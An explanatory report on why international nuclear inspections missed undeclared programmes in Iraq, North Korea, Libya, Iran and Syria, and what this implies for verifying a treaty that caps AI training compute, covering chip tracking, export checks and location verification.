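# Failures of international weapons inspections and what they imply for monitoring an AI treaty

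## What inspectors check, and what AI treaties would ask them to check

International weapons inspections check whether a state is keeping a treaty that bans or limits weapons. Under some treaties, an international organisation inspects. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, sends inspectors into civilian nuclear plants to check that uranium and plutonium stay in peaceful use, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visits chemical plants for a similar purpose. Under other treaties, chiefly those between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia, each side inspects the other. Inspectors have sometimes missed secret weapons work, failed to account for material in plants they visited regularly, or been refused entry. These failures matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because researchers and campaigners now propose international agreements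 to limit the most powerful AI systems, and most of these agreements would need their own inspectors.

### From declaration to finding

The IAEA calls its checks safeguards. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, each member state without nuclear weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement covering all its nuclear material. The state then submits a declaration of its nuclear material and plants. Inspectors visit the plants, compare the operator's records with the declaration, count items, measure a sample of them, and check the seals and cameras they left on earlier visits.

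The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines the stages from a discrepancy to non-compliance. A discrepancy is an inconsistency between the records, the state's reports and what inspectors observed. If it has an innocent cause, the matter closes. A serious or unresolved discrepancy becomes a possible anomaly, an unusual condition that might result from diversion (the removal of material for weapons or for unknown purposes) or that keeps the agency from reaching a conclusion about the state. Refusing inspectors access counts as a possible anomaly, as does any failure to attain a safeguards objective, "regardless of the reason". An anomaly is not yet an accusation, and a team of analysts weighs it against everything else the agency knows about the country, including satellite images, trade records and information from other governments. The team then recommends a conclusion, which the agency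 reviews every year. Non-compliance is a violation of the safeguards agreement, and the IAEA's Board of Governors, which consists of member states, decides how to respond to it.

Inspectors check a state's declaration for correctness and completeness. A declaration is correct if the declared items are as the state described them, so that a store listed with 40 kg of plutonium holds 40 kg. It is complete if the state declared everything it should have. Inspectors can test correctness by visiting the declared sites, but completeness is much harder to test because the declaration doesn't tell them where to look for an undeclared plant. The IAEA system dealt mainly with correctness for its first decades, until the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 led the agency to seek wider powers. Inspectors also had to check completeness in South Africa, but there the state cooperated.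 *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recounts that South Africa had voluntarily dismantled its nuclear weapons and gave inspectors access "any time, anywhere" so that they could reconstruct what it had done and confirm that nothing remained.

The IAEA's most favourable finding about a state, which it calls the broader conclusion, is that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. The agency draws this conclusion only for states that have accepted extra inspection rights, and bases it partly on finding "no indications" of undeclared material or activities. Because that part relies on an absence of evidence, its reliability depends on how thoroughly inspectors searched.

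### How much, how soon and how surely

Inspectors cannot account for every gram of nuclear material, so they need to know how large a loss matters. The IAEA uses the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be excluded. It is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction and makes up at least 20% of such uranium. These figures allow for losses in manufacture. The IAEA uses them as goals when planning inspections, and states may not divert smaller amounts either.

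Inspectors need to detect a diversion of nuclear material before the state builds a bomb with it. The IAEA therefore estimates a conversion time for each kind of material, which is the time a well-prepared state would need to turn it into metal bomb parts. The estimate is seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, one to three weeks for pure compounds such as plutonium oxide, one to three months for plutonium still inside spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Detection is timely if it happens within roughly the conversion time, so some stores need far more frequent visits than others.

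Then there is the question of how sure an inspector can be. The detection probability is the chance of noticing a diversion of a given size. Suppose a store has N containers with equal amounts of plutonium, and that removing a significant quantity would leave at least D of them short. If β is the chance of a miss that the agency will tolerate, the IAEA's formula for the number of containers to check is

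n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up.

With 100 containers of 2 kg each, anyone taking 8 kg would have to empty four, so D is 4. To have a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one empty container, inspectors must check 44. They need to check only 16 for a 50 per cent chance and six for a 20 per cent chance. The agency uses all three levels, depending on how much the check matters. The formula also assumes that inspectors will always recognise a short container when they measure it, but instruments are sometimes wrong, so the real chance can be lower.

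Instruments can also produce false alarms. In a plant that handles powders and liquids, the books and the measured stock rarely agree exactly, even when nobody has taken anything. Inspectors therefore assume nothing is missing unless the gap is larger than measurement error would plausibly produce. If they set the threshold at two standard deviations (the usual measure of how far results scatter), honest accounts will exceed it about 4.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.3 per cent at three. The IAEA generally aims for a false-alarm probability of around 1 per cent, so a hundred honest accounts would still produce one alarm on average, which somebody would have to investigate. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets larger real losses go undetected, and only more or better measurement can reduce both problems at once.

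For these reasons the IAEA offers "credible assurances" and accepts that absolute assurance is impossible. It also relies on deterrence, since a government that faces a fair chance of early exposure may decide not to cheat, although nobody can measure how often that happens.

### Inspecting a state and inspecting a rival

*Trust, but P(verify)*, a 2026 newsletter essay by Ankit Panda with James McKeon, distinguishes two practices that people often conflate when they draw nuclear lessons for AI. The first is verification inside a state, as in IAEA safeguards, where an outside body checks that a civilian industry really is civilian. The second is arms control, or verification between states, where each party judges whether the other's behaviour fits negotiated limits that allow weapons up to a ceiling. Arms control verification has no standard form. Inspection under the 1987 Intermediate-Range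 Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was extremely intrusive, while the monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty works entirely from a distance.

The early American-Soviet agreements had no inspectors, and each government relied on national technical means, its own satellites and sensors. Later treaties added visits, and the START I treaty of 1991 had a 74-page inspection protocol. The two sides exchanged data on every missile and bomber the treaty covered, tracked each one from when it entered the accounts until it was destroyed or converted, and made short-notice visits to check the data. A joint commission dealt with complaints.

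Rival governments negotiating an arms treaty aim to detect a "significant" violation with "acceptable" probability, according to Mayhew and colleagues, rather than to catch every violation. Each government decides what those two words mean before it negotiates with the other. What counts as significant also depends on what the treaty allows. One or two hidden warheads would hardly matter if the treaty allowed thousands, but they could matter enormously if all other warheads had been abolished.

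The 1963 test ban negotiations show how political the choice is. Seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so a complete ban would have required visits to suspicious sites. According to Mark Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each figure reflected a government's judgment of how much doubt it could accept, rather than a finding from seismology. Inspectors on the ground could also spy. The two sides had other disagreements as well, and the treaty that year did not cover underground tests.

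### Why AI proposals begin with chips

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations over data. The computing resource this takes is called compute and is usually measured in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one operation on a pair of numbers. An agreement might cap the compute anyone may use to train a new model, which is the example in the Lowy Institute's September 2026 article *AI needs trust*. It might instead require a licence or an advance declaration above some compute threshold. Several proposals also limit how much processing speed one operator may assemble, regardless of its intended use.

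Compute appeals to treaty designers because it depends on physical objects. Large data centres are buildings that draw a lot of power, and the specialised chips inside them come from very few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a survey of enforcement measures, list the bottlenecks. One company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that advanced chips require. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. A body that could watch those factories would know roughly how many chips exist, much as the IAEA tries to know how much plutonium does. (The survey covers only agreements that work through hardware, so it cannot show that hardware is the best place to start.)

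The old distinction between correctness and completeness applies easily to AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into keeping monitored chips from being used to break the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. The first task is a matter of correctness, and the third is a matter of completeness.

Four of the eight proposals in the survey give figures for where the line should lie. They are *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, November 2025), *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). Koopmanschap and Barten compare them as follows.

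| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Oversight begins at (FLOP) | Rules on processing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for further training of an existing model | 10²² (monitoring) | Monitoring from 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ (licence) | Licence from 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, ban above 10¹⁹ |
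| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ (licence) | Licence from 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, ban above 10²⁰ |

The bans differ by a factor of a thousand, which would matter to inspectors. An H100, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick, performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in training. The ceilings on speed in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* therefore correspond to about 10,000 and 100,000 such chips, which means large industrial sites. Scher and colleagues would start monitoring at 16 chips, which fit in two ordinary AI servers. Sixteen chips running without pause would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Their threshold would therefore bring small clusters under monitoring well before those clusters could carry out a banned run, but inspectors would have far more places to watch.

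The compute threshold is only loosely comparable to the significant quantity in nuclear safeguards. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes little, but the compute needed for a dangerous model falls as developers find more efficient methods. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a threshold would have to come down over time to keep covering the same capabilities. More actors could then break the rules, with smaller facilities. An AI inspectorate would also need its own version of conversion time, an estimate of the time between the start of a forbidden training run and the use of the finished model. If that is a matter of weeks, annual inspections would usually find a violation too late to prevent the model's use.

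### A duty to declare: Daley's reference case

Daley works through an agreement that would demand less of the United States and China, as rivals, than a cap on AI development. Each country would declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of compute on the chips the agreement covers. A run above that threshold would be legal only if its owner declared it and accepted monitoring. Both countries could keep building more capable models, but each should have advance warning of the other's large runs.

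Under such a treaty, national law in each country would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records of chip use. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive narrowly specified, authenticated records or reports and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the secretariat found signs of a breach, it could request managed access, a visit arranged so that inspectors can answer their question without seeing unrelated secrets. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

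In Panda and McKeon's terms, this is a hybrid. The parties are rivals, as in arms control, but the daily work of checking a mostly commercial industry's records against its stock of equipment is close to what the IAEA does. The parts borrowed from each model may not fit together well, because a joint secretariat would answer to two parties that distrust each other, and private companies would hold most of the secrets at stake. Daley's central claim is that in AI, progress on one familiar verification problem can make another worse. For instance, a measure that gives more assurance may also expose valuable secrets.

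The case also depends on conditions that Daley assumes without argument. Both governments must expect AI development to continue. Neither can believe that a short lead would turn into a lasting monopoly, and each must think it would lose more from an emergency scramble to catch up than it could gain by hiding a run. If a big enough lead does bring permanent advantage, the government that is behind will welcome warning, but the leader will have no reason to give it. Other countries also host relevant chips and cloud services, so a real agreement would need their help.

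The Lowy Institute article treats verification as the major obstacle to an agreement, since a state that cannot check on the others will assume the worst and cheat. Panda and McKeon say that technology limited what was possible in the nuclear field but politics was the main obstacle, and they expect the same in AI. The haggling over three or seven inspections supports their view. Better instruments would have reduced the doubt, but the two governments would still have had to agree on how much doubt to accept.

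### Where diplomacy stood in December 2026

No treaty on AI provides for inspections. On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models among the framework's proposed contents. Guterres wants states to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), but he leaves office at the end of December.

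The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify the risks of the most advanced systems (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Such an agreement would fall far short of a right to enter a data centre. In the same speech he repeated his appeal to launch negotiations on a binding instrument for lethal autonomous weapons, so even that narrower subject does not yet have the treaty talks he wants.

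France has been gathering signatures for a separate text, the Paris Call for AI Security. In a video message to the Barbados summit, President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, allAfrica reports. He also argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to its principles.

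## Undeclared nuclear sites and how they came to light

Between 1991 and 2009, undeclared nuclear work came to light in Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. All five countries belonged to the NPT and had comprehensive safeguards agreements with the IAEA. In four of them, inspectors had been visiting declared plants for years while undeclared work went on elsewhere. The exception was North Korea, where inspectors had only just arrived when their samples pointed to undeclared work.

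### Why inspectors kept to declared plants

From the early 1970s until 1991, the IAEA judged a country one plant at a time. If a reactor's books agreed with the material inside it, the reactor passed. Rockwood, in *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, recalls that inspectors did check for undeclared production inside declared plants, research reactors in particular, but did not look for nuclear material anywhere else in the country. (Rockwood worked in the agency's legal office from 1985 to 2013.)

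John Carlson explains in a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center that the agency believed any secret programme would have links to the declared one, so careful checks at declared plants would expose it. PNNL, an American government laboratory, recorded conversations with inspectors from the 1990s in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*. One inspector describes the prevailing assumption that a state which had signed the NPT would by definition keep to it.

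The sampling formula for plutonium stores gives only the chance of catching somebody who empties declared containers. If a state makes its plutonium in a plant it never declared, those containers all stay full, and inspectors could open every one without learning anything about the undeclared plant.

Rockwood argues that the law never confined inspectors in this way. The model text for comprehensive agreements, which IAEA members negotiated in 1970 and 1971, gives the agency "the right and the obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all of a state's nuclear material. The drafters rejected one government's proposal that inspection "be concerned solely with the material reported upon by the state concerned". In September 1991 the Board of Governors asked the Director General to verify the completeness of South Africa's inventory as well as its correctness, and in February 1993 it called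 for the same in North Korea. The Additional Protocol, the model agreement that widens what states declare and where inspectors may go, dates from 1997, so the authority to check completeness cannot have come from it.

Not every government accepts this. Russia began challenging the agency's practice of evaluating a state as a whole in 2012. *Iran and the Evolution of Safeguards* (Hibbs, 2015) reports that Iran was still denying the agency's authority to verify that a state's declaration is complete in December 2014. Some critics accept that inspectors may follow up signs of undeclared work but say they may not go looking for them. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, answered such doubts in 1995 with the old joke about the man who looks for his key under a street lamp because the light is better there.

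Rockwood writes as an advocate for the agency, but the drafting record is hard to dispute. The sceptics' best evidence is probably the agency's conduct, because lawyers often interpret a treaty by how its parties have applied it, and for twenty years nobody applied this one to undeclared sites.

A right to check completeness is also of little use without a practical way to exercise it. Comprehensive agreements allow a "special inspection" at an undeclared location, but asking for one amounted to accusing the state. *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023), a former inspector's account of three disarmament missions, finds that special inspections went unused for fifty years with only two minor exceptions: Romania in 1992, where a new government had itself reported the old regime's breach, and North Korea in 1993.

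Inspectors under an AI agreement could unintentionally fall into the same habit. The joint secretariat in Daley's reference case would spend much of its time comparing operators' records with an inventory of chips it already knew about. The records could match the inventory every time while somebody trained a model on chips outside it.

### Six discoveries

Iran's plants at Natanz and Fordow came to light seven years apart, which makes six discoveries in five countries.

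| Case | What existed | How long it went unreported | What inspectors were doing in the country | First lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, to 1991 | A full weapons programme, from uranium extraction to bomb development | Much of the 1980s | Visiting four locations at one research centre, twice a year | Inspections that the UN imposed after the Gulf War, aided by member states' intelligence |
| North Korea, 1992 | More plutonium separation than the state had declared | From before inspections began | Checking the state's first declaration | The IAEA's own samples |
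| Libya, 2003 | An unfinished enrichment programme and drawings for a bomb | About two decades | Routine visits to a research reactor | Western intelligence on Libya's supplier, then Libya's own disclosure |
| Natanz, Iran, 2002 | A large enrichment plant under construction | Nearly twenty years for the wider secret programme | Checking declared material, with a few voluntary visits elsewhere | A briefing by member states |
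| Fordow, Iran, 2009 | A second enrichment plant, inside a mountain | At least two years | Regular inspections at Natanz and other declared sites | Western intelligence, then a letter from Iran |
| Al Kibar, Syria, 2007 | A nearly complete reactor, with fuel and a plant to make it | The reactor until 2007, the fuel until 2026 | Inspecting the small declared programme | Israeli intelligence for the reactor, Syria's new government for the fuel |

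The list contains only programmes that somebody eventually found. It therefore cannot yield a detection rate, because nobody knows how many others there were.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq's declared nuclear work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre south of Baghdad with hundreds of buildings. Inspectors had access to four locations there: two research reactors (one with almost no power), a store for fresh fuel and a very small pilot plant for making fuel. Rich Hooper, an IAEA statistician who took part in 15 inspections of Iraq after the war, told PNNL's interviewers that every element of the weapons programme had begun at Tuwaitha.

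By 1991 Iraq's nuclear programme ranged from a phosphate mine that supplied uranium to a laboratory for developing the bomb. Iraq was working on two ways to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235. One used gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that Iraq had to shop for abroad. The other used large magnets to bend a beam of uranium ions. The lighter ions followed a slightly tighter curve and could be collected separately. American scientists had enriched uranium this way at Oak Ridge during the Second World War. Iraq built almost all of its equipment for this method itself, at Tarmiya and other sites.

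The Gulf War ended Iraq's control over what inspectors saw. In April 1991 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which let inspectors go anywhere at any time, interview anybody and demand any document. Iraq's first declaration under the new rules was one page long and stated that it had no nuclear programme, even though it had already declared one.

The first team arrived in mid-May and photographed Tarmiya, a plant that Iraq said had no nuclear purpose. In Vienna, a veteran of the Manhattan Project studied the photographs and said Iraq had meant to enrich uranium to about 5 per cent in a large hall and then further in a smaller one, as the Americans had done at Oak Ridge. On the second inspection, a team photographed a huge circular magnet on a truck while Iraqi soldiers fired at them. By the third, in July, Iraq had prepared a new declaration in which it admitted Tarmiya's purpose.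 On the sixth, after a tip from a source inside the country, inspectors found the document that proved Iraq had worked on the bomb itself.

Even inspectors who could go anywhere needed someone who recognised an obsolete technique. They also needed a lot of time. The agency did not find Iraq's declaration acceptable until late 1996 or 1997, by which time it had grown to several thousand pages.

One of the IAEA's weapons experts, who joined the Iraq team some months after the first inspections, thinks the agency could have known something about the programme earlier. Iraq's centrifuge purchases had left clear traces in open sources by the late 1980s, and some governments' intelligence services were aware of them, but nobody pressed the agency to ask questions. Hardly anyone outside a core group of Iraqis seems to have known about the magnets, though, so a more alert agency would probably have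 seen part of the programme and missed Tarmiya.

Carlson's paper explains the miss differently, saying there were "no obvious links" between the secret programme and the declared one. This can be reconciled with Hooper's remark that everything began at Tuwaitha if Carlson means links that would show in Iraq's declared accounts. Iraq drew on uranium at an early stage of processing, which routine inspections did not then cover, so those accounts could balance. The programmes were connected through people, equipment and neighbouring buildings, which inspectors in the 1980s were not examining.

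### North Korea's plutonium statement

North Korea had signed the NPT years earlier but accepted safeguards only in 1992. In its first declaration, it reported separating a few grams of plutonium. When Blix and IAEA staff visited, their hosts showed them a "chemical laboratory" that was larger than a standard reprocessing plant.

Reprocessing means dissolving spent reactor fuel and separating out the plutonium. The separation is never perfect, so traces of plutonium stay behind in the liquid waste. Plutonium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different weights, and their proportions depend largely on how long the fuel spent in the reactor. Reprocessing cannot change those proportions, because the isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions. If a batch of fuel yields plutonium that is 95 per cent plutonium-239 (an invented figure), the traces in its waste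 must be 95 per cent plutonium-239 too.

In North Korea, inspectors took samples of the declared plutonium and the reprocessing waste, and wiped surfaces inside the building for stray particles. Laboratory analysis showed that the isotopes in the plutonium differed from those in the waste. Some of the waste must have come from fuel other than the batch North Korea had described, so the country had separated plutonium it had not declared.

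A mismatch of this kind proves that another batch existed but doesn't show how big it was. The batch could have been anything from a laboratory experiment to enough material for a weapon. To narrow that range, inspectors needed to examine waste sites, and satellite images from member states showed where one might be. The Board backed a special inspection, which North Korea refused.

Luck played a part in this success. The agency had only recently acquired the sampling technique, through its work in Iraq. According to Hooper, North Korea accepted it voluntarily, two years before states were obliged to. North Korean officials evidently did not realise how much a laboratory could learn from a wipe, and a government that did might have refused.

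Still, the Belfer Center paper is right to classify North Korea as "not a case of safeguards failure". The undeclared separation happened before inspectors had any access, and they caught the discrepancy almost as soon as they arrived. But detection did not stop the programme. North Korea later expelled the inspectors, announced that it was leaving the NPT and became the only violator of the treaty to acquire nuclear weapons.

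### Libya, Natanz and Fordow

Libya bought much of its nuclear programme from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani scientist who sold centrifuge technology. The IAEA's routine work in Libya focused on a Soviet-supplied research reactor at Tajura, near Tripoli, and did not reveal the purchases, though Western intelligence services knew a lot about them. After secret negotiations with the United States and Britain, Libya disclosed the programme in late 2003 and gave it up, and the two governments passed what they knew to the agency.

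Kelley, who took part in the inspections that followed, describes Libya's programme as failing and thinks the 2003 invasion of Iraq persuaded Libya to abandon it. Even the intelligence services had not known that Libya had acquired drawings and instructions for a nuclear bomb along with the centrifuge know-how. Experts had also ranked Libya low as a threat because its own industry could not have supported a weapons programme, but they overlooked what its government had the money to buy.

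Iran's case is less simple because suspicion came long before proof. Its safeguards agreement dated from 1974, and for 29 years the IAEA never cited it for an infraction. During the 1990s, several governments told the IAEA about possible undeclared work. Iran agreed to "transparency visits", informal trips outside the normal inspection routine, some to sites named in news reports. According to Hibbs, inspectors could not confirm any undeclared activity. A former head of safeguards later claimed, from memory, that by early 2002 agency staff had suspected Iran of non-compliance for about five years.

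The agency had general allegations about Iran throughout the 1990s but nothing tied to a particular site until 2002, when member states briefed it about a large centrifuge plant under construction at Natanz. Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix, visited the plant in February 2003. The agency soon concluded that Iran had concealed nuclear work for twenty years, including experiments in enriching uranium and separating plutonium.

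Once inspectors had that lead, they learned much more. Iran let them visit additional sites in 2004 and 2005, and they collected samples and documents and conducted interviews. But Hibbs judges that the most startling revelations came from Iran's own admissions. Iran might have made fewer of these if inspectors hadn't asked better and better questions, so the visits may deserve more credit than Hibbs gives them.

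Fordow, a site inside a mountain near Qom, came to light while the IAEA was already investigating Iran and regularly inspecting Natanz. In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it was building another enrichment plant. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that their intelligence services had been following the site. Iran said construction had begun in 2007.

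Iran denied breaking any rule. It said it had to declare a new plant only six months before bringing in nuclear material. The agency held Iran to a stricter rule, under which a state must report a plant as soon as it decides to build one. Iran had accepted that rule in 2003 but disowned it in 2007. Whether a half-built plant counts as undeclared therefore depends on when the duty to declare begins. An AI agreement would have to specify when that duty begins for data centres, which also take time to build and fill with chips.

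### Al Kibar, from the bombing to the fuel

Syria's only declared reactor was a small research unit from China. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Al Kibar, in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor. The IAEA had never visited it, and Bashar al-Assad, then Syria's president, described it as an unused military building. Commercial satellite pictures from shortly before the attack showed a large square structure and what looked like a pumping station on the Euphrates less than a kilometre away. Al-Bab's *UN agency accuses former Syrian regime of covert nuclear activities* (2026) notes that the building closely matched a known North Korean reactor in shape and size.

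Israel did not take its evidence to the IAEA before bombing the reactor at Al Kibar. Carlson attributes this partly to the agency's slow handling of Iran, which had convinced Israel that it could not rely on the process for its security. Israel also feared that a successful investigation would end with Syria running the reactor under safeguards and keeping the option of building a bomb later. Because of the bombing, inspectors lost the chance to see an almost finished reactor, and Syria then destroyed more evidence by clearing the site. Kelley's first lesson from the missions in South Africa, Iraq and Libya is that nobody should destroy evidence before inspectors have analysed it.

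Davenport (2026) writes in *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* that Syria refused access when the IAEA first asked in 2008, but according to the Belfer Center paper, Syria allowed one visit and then refused any more. The IAEA never requested a special inspection, but it gathered enough evidence for its Board to find Syria in non-compliance in June 2011, nearly four years after the air strike.

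The reactor's fuel was still missing. In 2024, shortly before his fall, Assad let inspectors take samples at three locations connected with Al Kibar, and the samples contained uranium from human activity, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025). The new government promised unrestricted access in June 2025. On 17 July 2026 it wrote to the agency that it had discovered a store of nuclear material at an undeclared site.

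American officials told reporters that the material was yellowcake, a powder made from uranium ore. But inspectors who went there in August found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them already made into fuel rods (Murphy 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). This was more telling because fuel rods imply a reactor, while yellowcake has many uses. Excavation at Al Kibar also uncovered cooling equipment of the kind a reactor needs. The IAEA listed the reactor, a fuel plant and the fuel store as facilities that Syria should have declared, and in September 2026 the Board voted unanimously to close the case (Asharq Al-Awsat, *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe into Syria’s Past Secret Nuclear*).

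Intelligence had led Israel to the reactor, but 73 tonnes of uranium stayed outside safeguards for another 19 years and came under them only after a change of government. Finding one secret building evidently does not make a country's declaration complete, even when every major intelligence service knows to watch that country.

### Did the inspections fail?

Routine inspection failed to give the first warning in five of the six cases. The weapons expert from the Iraq team objects that critics have made the agency a scapegoat. In his view, the whole international community had misunderstood the task, and inspectors did the limited job governments had given them.

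This is partly right, but it is hard to reconcile with Rockwood's reading of the law. If comprehensive agreements had obliged the IAEA since the early 1970s to check that states' declarations were complete, then the agency was neglecting a duty, with its members' consent. Governments share the blame because they set the budget, treated special inspections as an insult and withheld their intelligence. Still, the agency could have asked for more, and it rarely did so before 1991.

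The IAEA could not have found some of what it missed in Iraq in the 1980s. Nobody sold satellite images sharp enough to show objects a metre across until the end of 1999, so the agency had no independent view of Iraq from above. Its laboratories did not yet have the particle analysis that later revealed undeclared nuclear work at Tarmiya and in North Korea. No plausible change to routine inspections would have uncovered the magnets that Iraq made domestically and told almost nobody about.

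The building at Al Kibar, by contrast, stood in plain view of commercial satellites. Anyone could have bought a picture of it, but without a tip there was little reason to single it out from all the other buildings in Syria. Inspectors had the same problem in Iran during the 1990s, when they had suspicions but did not know where to look. More money would have helped, up to a point. The Belfer Center paper puts the annual safeguards budget at a little over 3 per cent of the New York City police budget, and most of the safeguards money goes on routine work at declared plants.

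The case that the agency failed is strongest for Iraq's centrifuge purchases. The signs were public, and the agency could have read trade reports and asked Iraq about them without new legal powers, but nobody there had that job. Inspectors could also have asked what went on in the rest of Tuwaitha, although Iraq might well have refused to answer.

Iraq also provides the best evidence that inspectors can judge whether a country's declaration is complete when they have the means. From November 2002 until the invasion in March 2003, the IAEA looked for signs that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and found none. The American government insisted that the programme had restarted and went to war, but the inspectors were right. They had a dedicated team of just over twenty people, more than a decade of records and the right to go anywhere.

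The same weapons expert calls these "dream conditions for verification" and doubts that any government would grant them voluntarily. Iraq had to accept them because it had lost a war. Neither the United States nor China would be negotiating an AI agreement after a defeat, so either could refuse any inspection right it disliked.

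## Finding hidden data centres and untracked AI chips

Some of the search for undeclared AI work would not require entering a rival's data centres. Inspectors could start at the factories and follow each chip to the building where it ends up. They could also start with the buildings and look for possible hidden data centres, which are undeclared sites with enough AI chips to fall under an agreement. Both approaches have nuclear precedents. Western intelligence services learned of Libya's programme through its supplier, and they tracked Fordow while it was still under construction.

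### Following chips from the factory

Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 survey covers three tasks, and they think known methods could handle two of them: keeping monitored chips within the rules and bringing newly made chips under monitoring. For new chips, they describe a system in which authorities would track every AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging until its owner installed it in a monitored data centre. Authorities would normally refuse any transfer outside the system. If they could not track what a factory made, the factory would have to stop production.

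Bottlenecks in chip production make tracking feasible. TSMC dominates both fabrication and the advanced packaging that frontier AI chips need, and nobody else offers that packaging at a comparable scale. If tracking broke down, governments could halt production at a handful of plants. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't worry much about secret factories for now, because a plant that can make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build covertly. Iraq, by contrast, mined its own uranium and built most of its enrichment magnets at home.

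Huawei makes AI chips through a separate Chinese supply chain, so a tracking system would need access to factories in China as well as to TSMC's. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's production. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026, and that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. Koopmanschap and Barten leave aside how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, so they are confident only about the technical side.

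Their comparison of eight proposals suggests that the people who wrote them have thought more about listing chips than about monitoring chip factories. Seven proposals include a registry of chip locations, and only three include factory inspections.

### What export enforcement already checks

Chips become harder to follow once the maker sells them. Nvidia sells some directly, some through server builders, and some through distributors who supply many small resellers around the world. The United States restricts where the most advanced chips may go, and its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to find out whether buyers comply. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares methods that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could introduce within about a year. Six of the methods test where a chip is.

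| Method | What happens | Maturity | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Auditors trace a sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records | Relatively established | Low |
| On-site inspection | Inspectors visit and compare serial numbers with the records | Established | High |
| Remote video inspection | Auditors watch through fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium |
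| Directed video walkthrough | Staff carry a camera wherever the auditor tells them to go | Relatively established | Medium |
| Random return request | The owner must quickly send in particular chips | Novel | High |
| Location check by signal delay | A server at a known place times the chip's reply to a message | Novel | High |

Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on their own judgement, not on measured detection rates. They call a method novel if nobody uses it for export enforcement yet, even if the technology exists.

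The location check uses a cryptographic key unique to each advanced chip. A trusted server sends a message, the chip uses its key to prove its identity in the reply, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald report estimated costs of less than $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. In March 2026 the Foreign Affairs Committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously passed a bill that would require some form of location check on exported AI chips.

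A chip can respond only when it is running and connected, so the method does not cover shipping or storage, when chips may well be diverted. The measurement can also be tampered with. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore use it as a first check and send inspectors when something looks wrong.

Return requests need less technology. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If a company had bought 10,000 chips and passed on 1,000 of them, BIS would need to request only 30 for a 95 per cent chance of picking one that the company no longer has, by the formula the IAEA uses for plutonium containers. The burden on honest owners would be small, since data centres replace faulty chips anyway.

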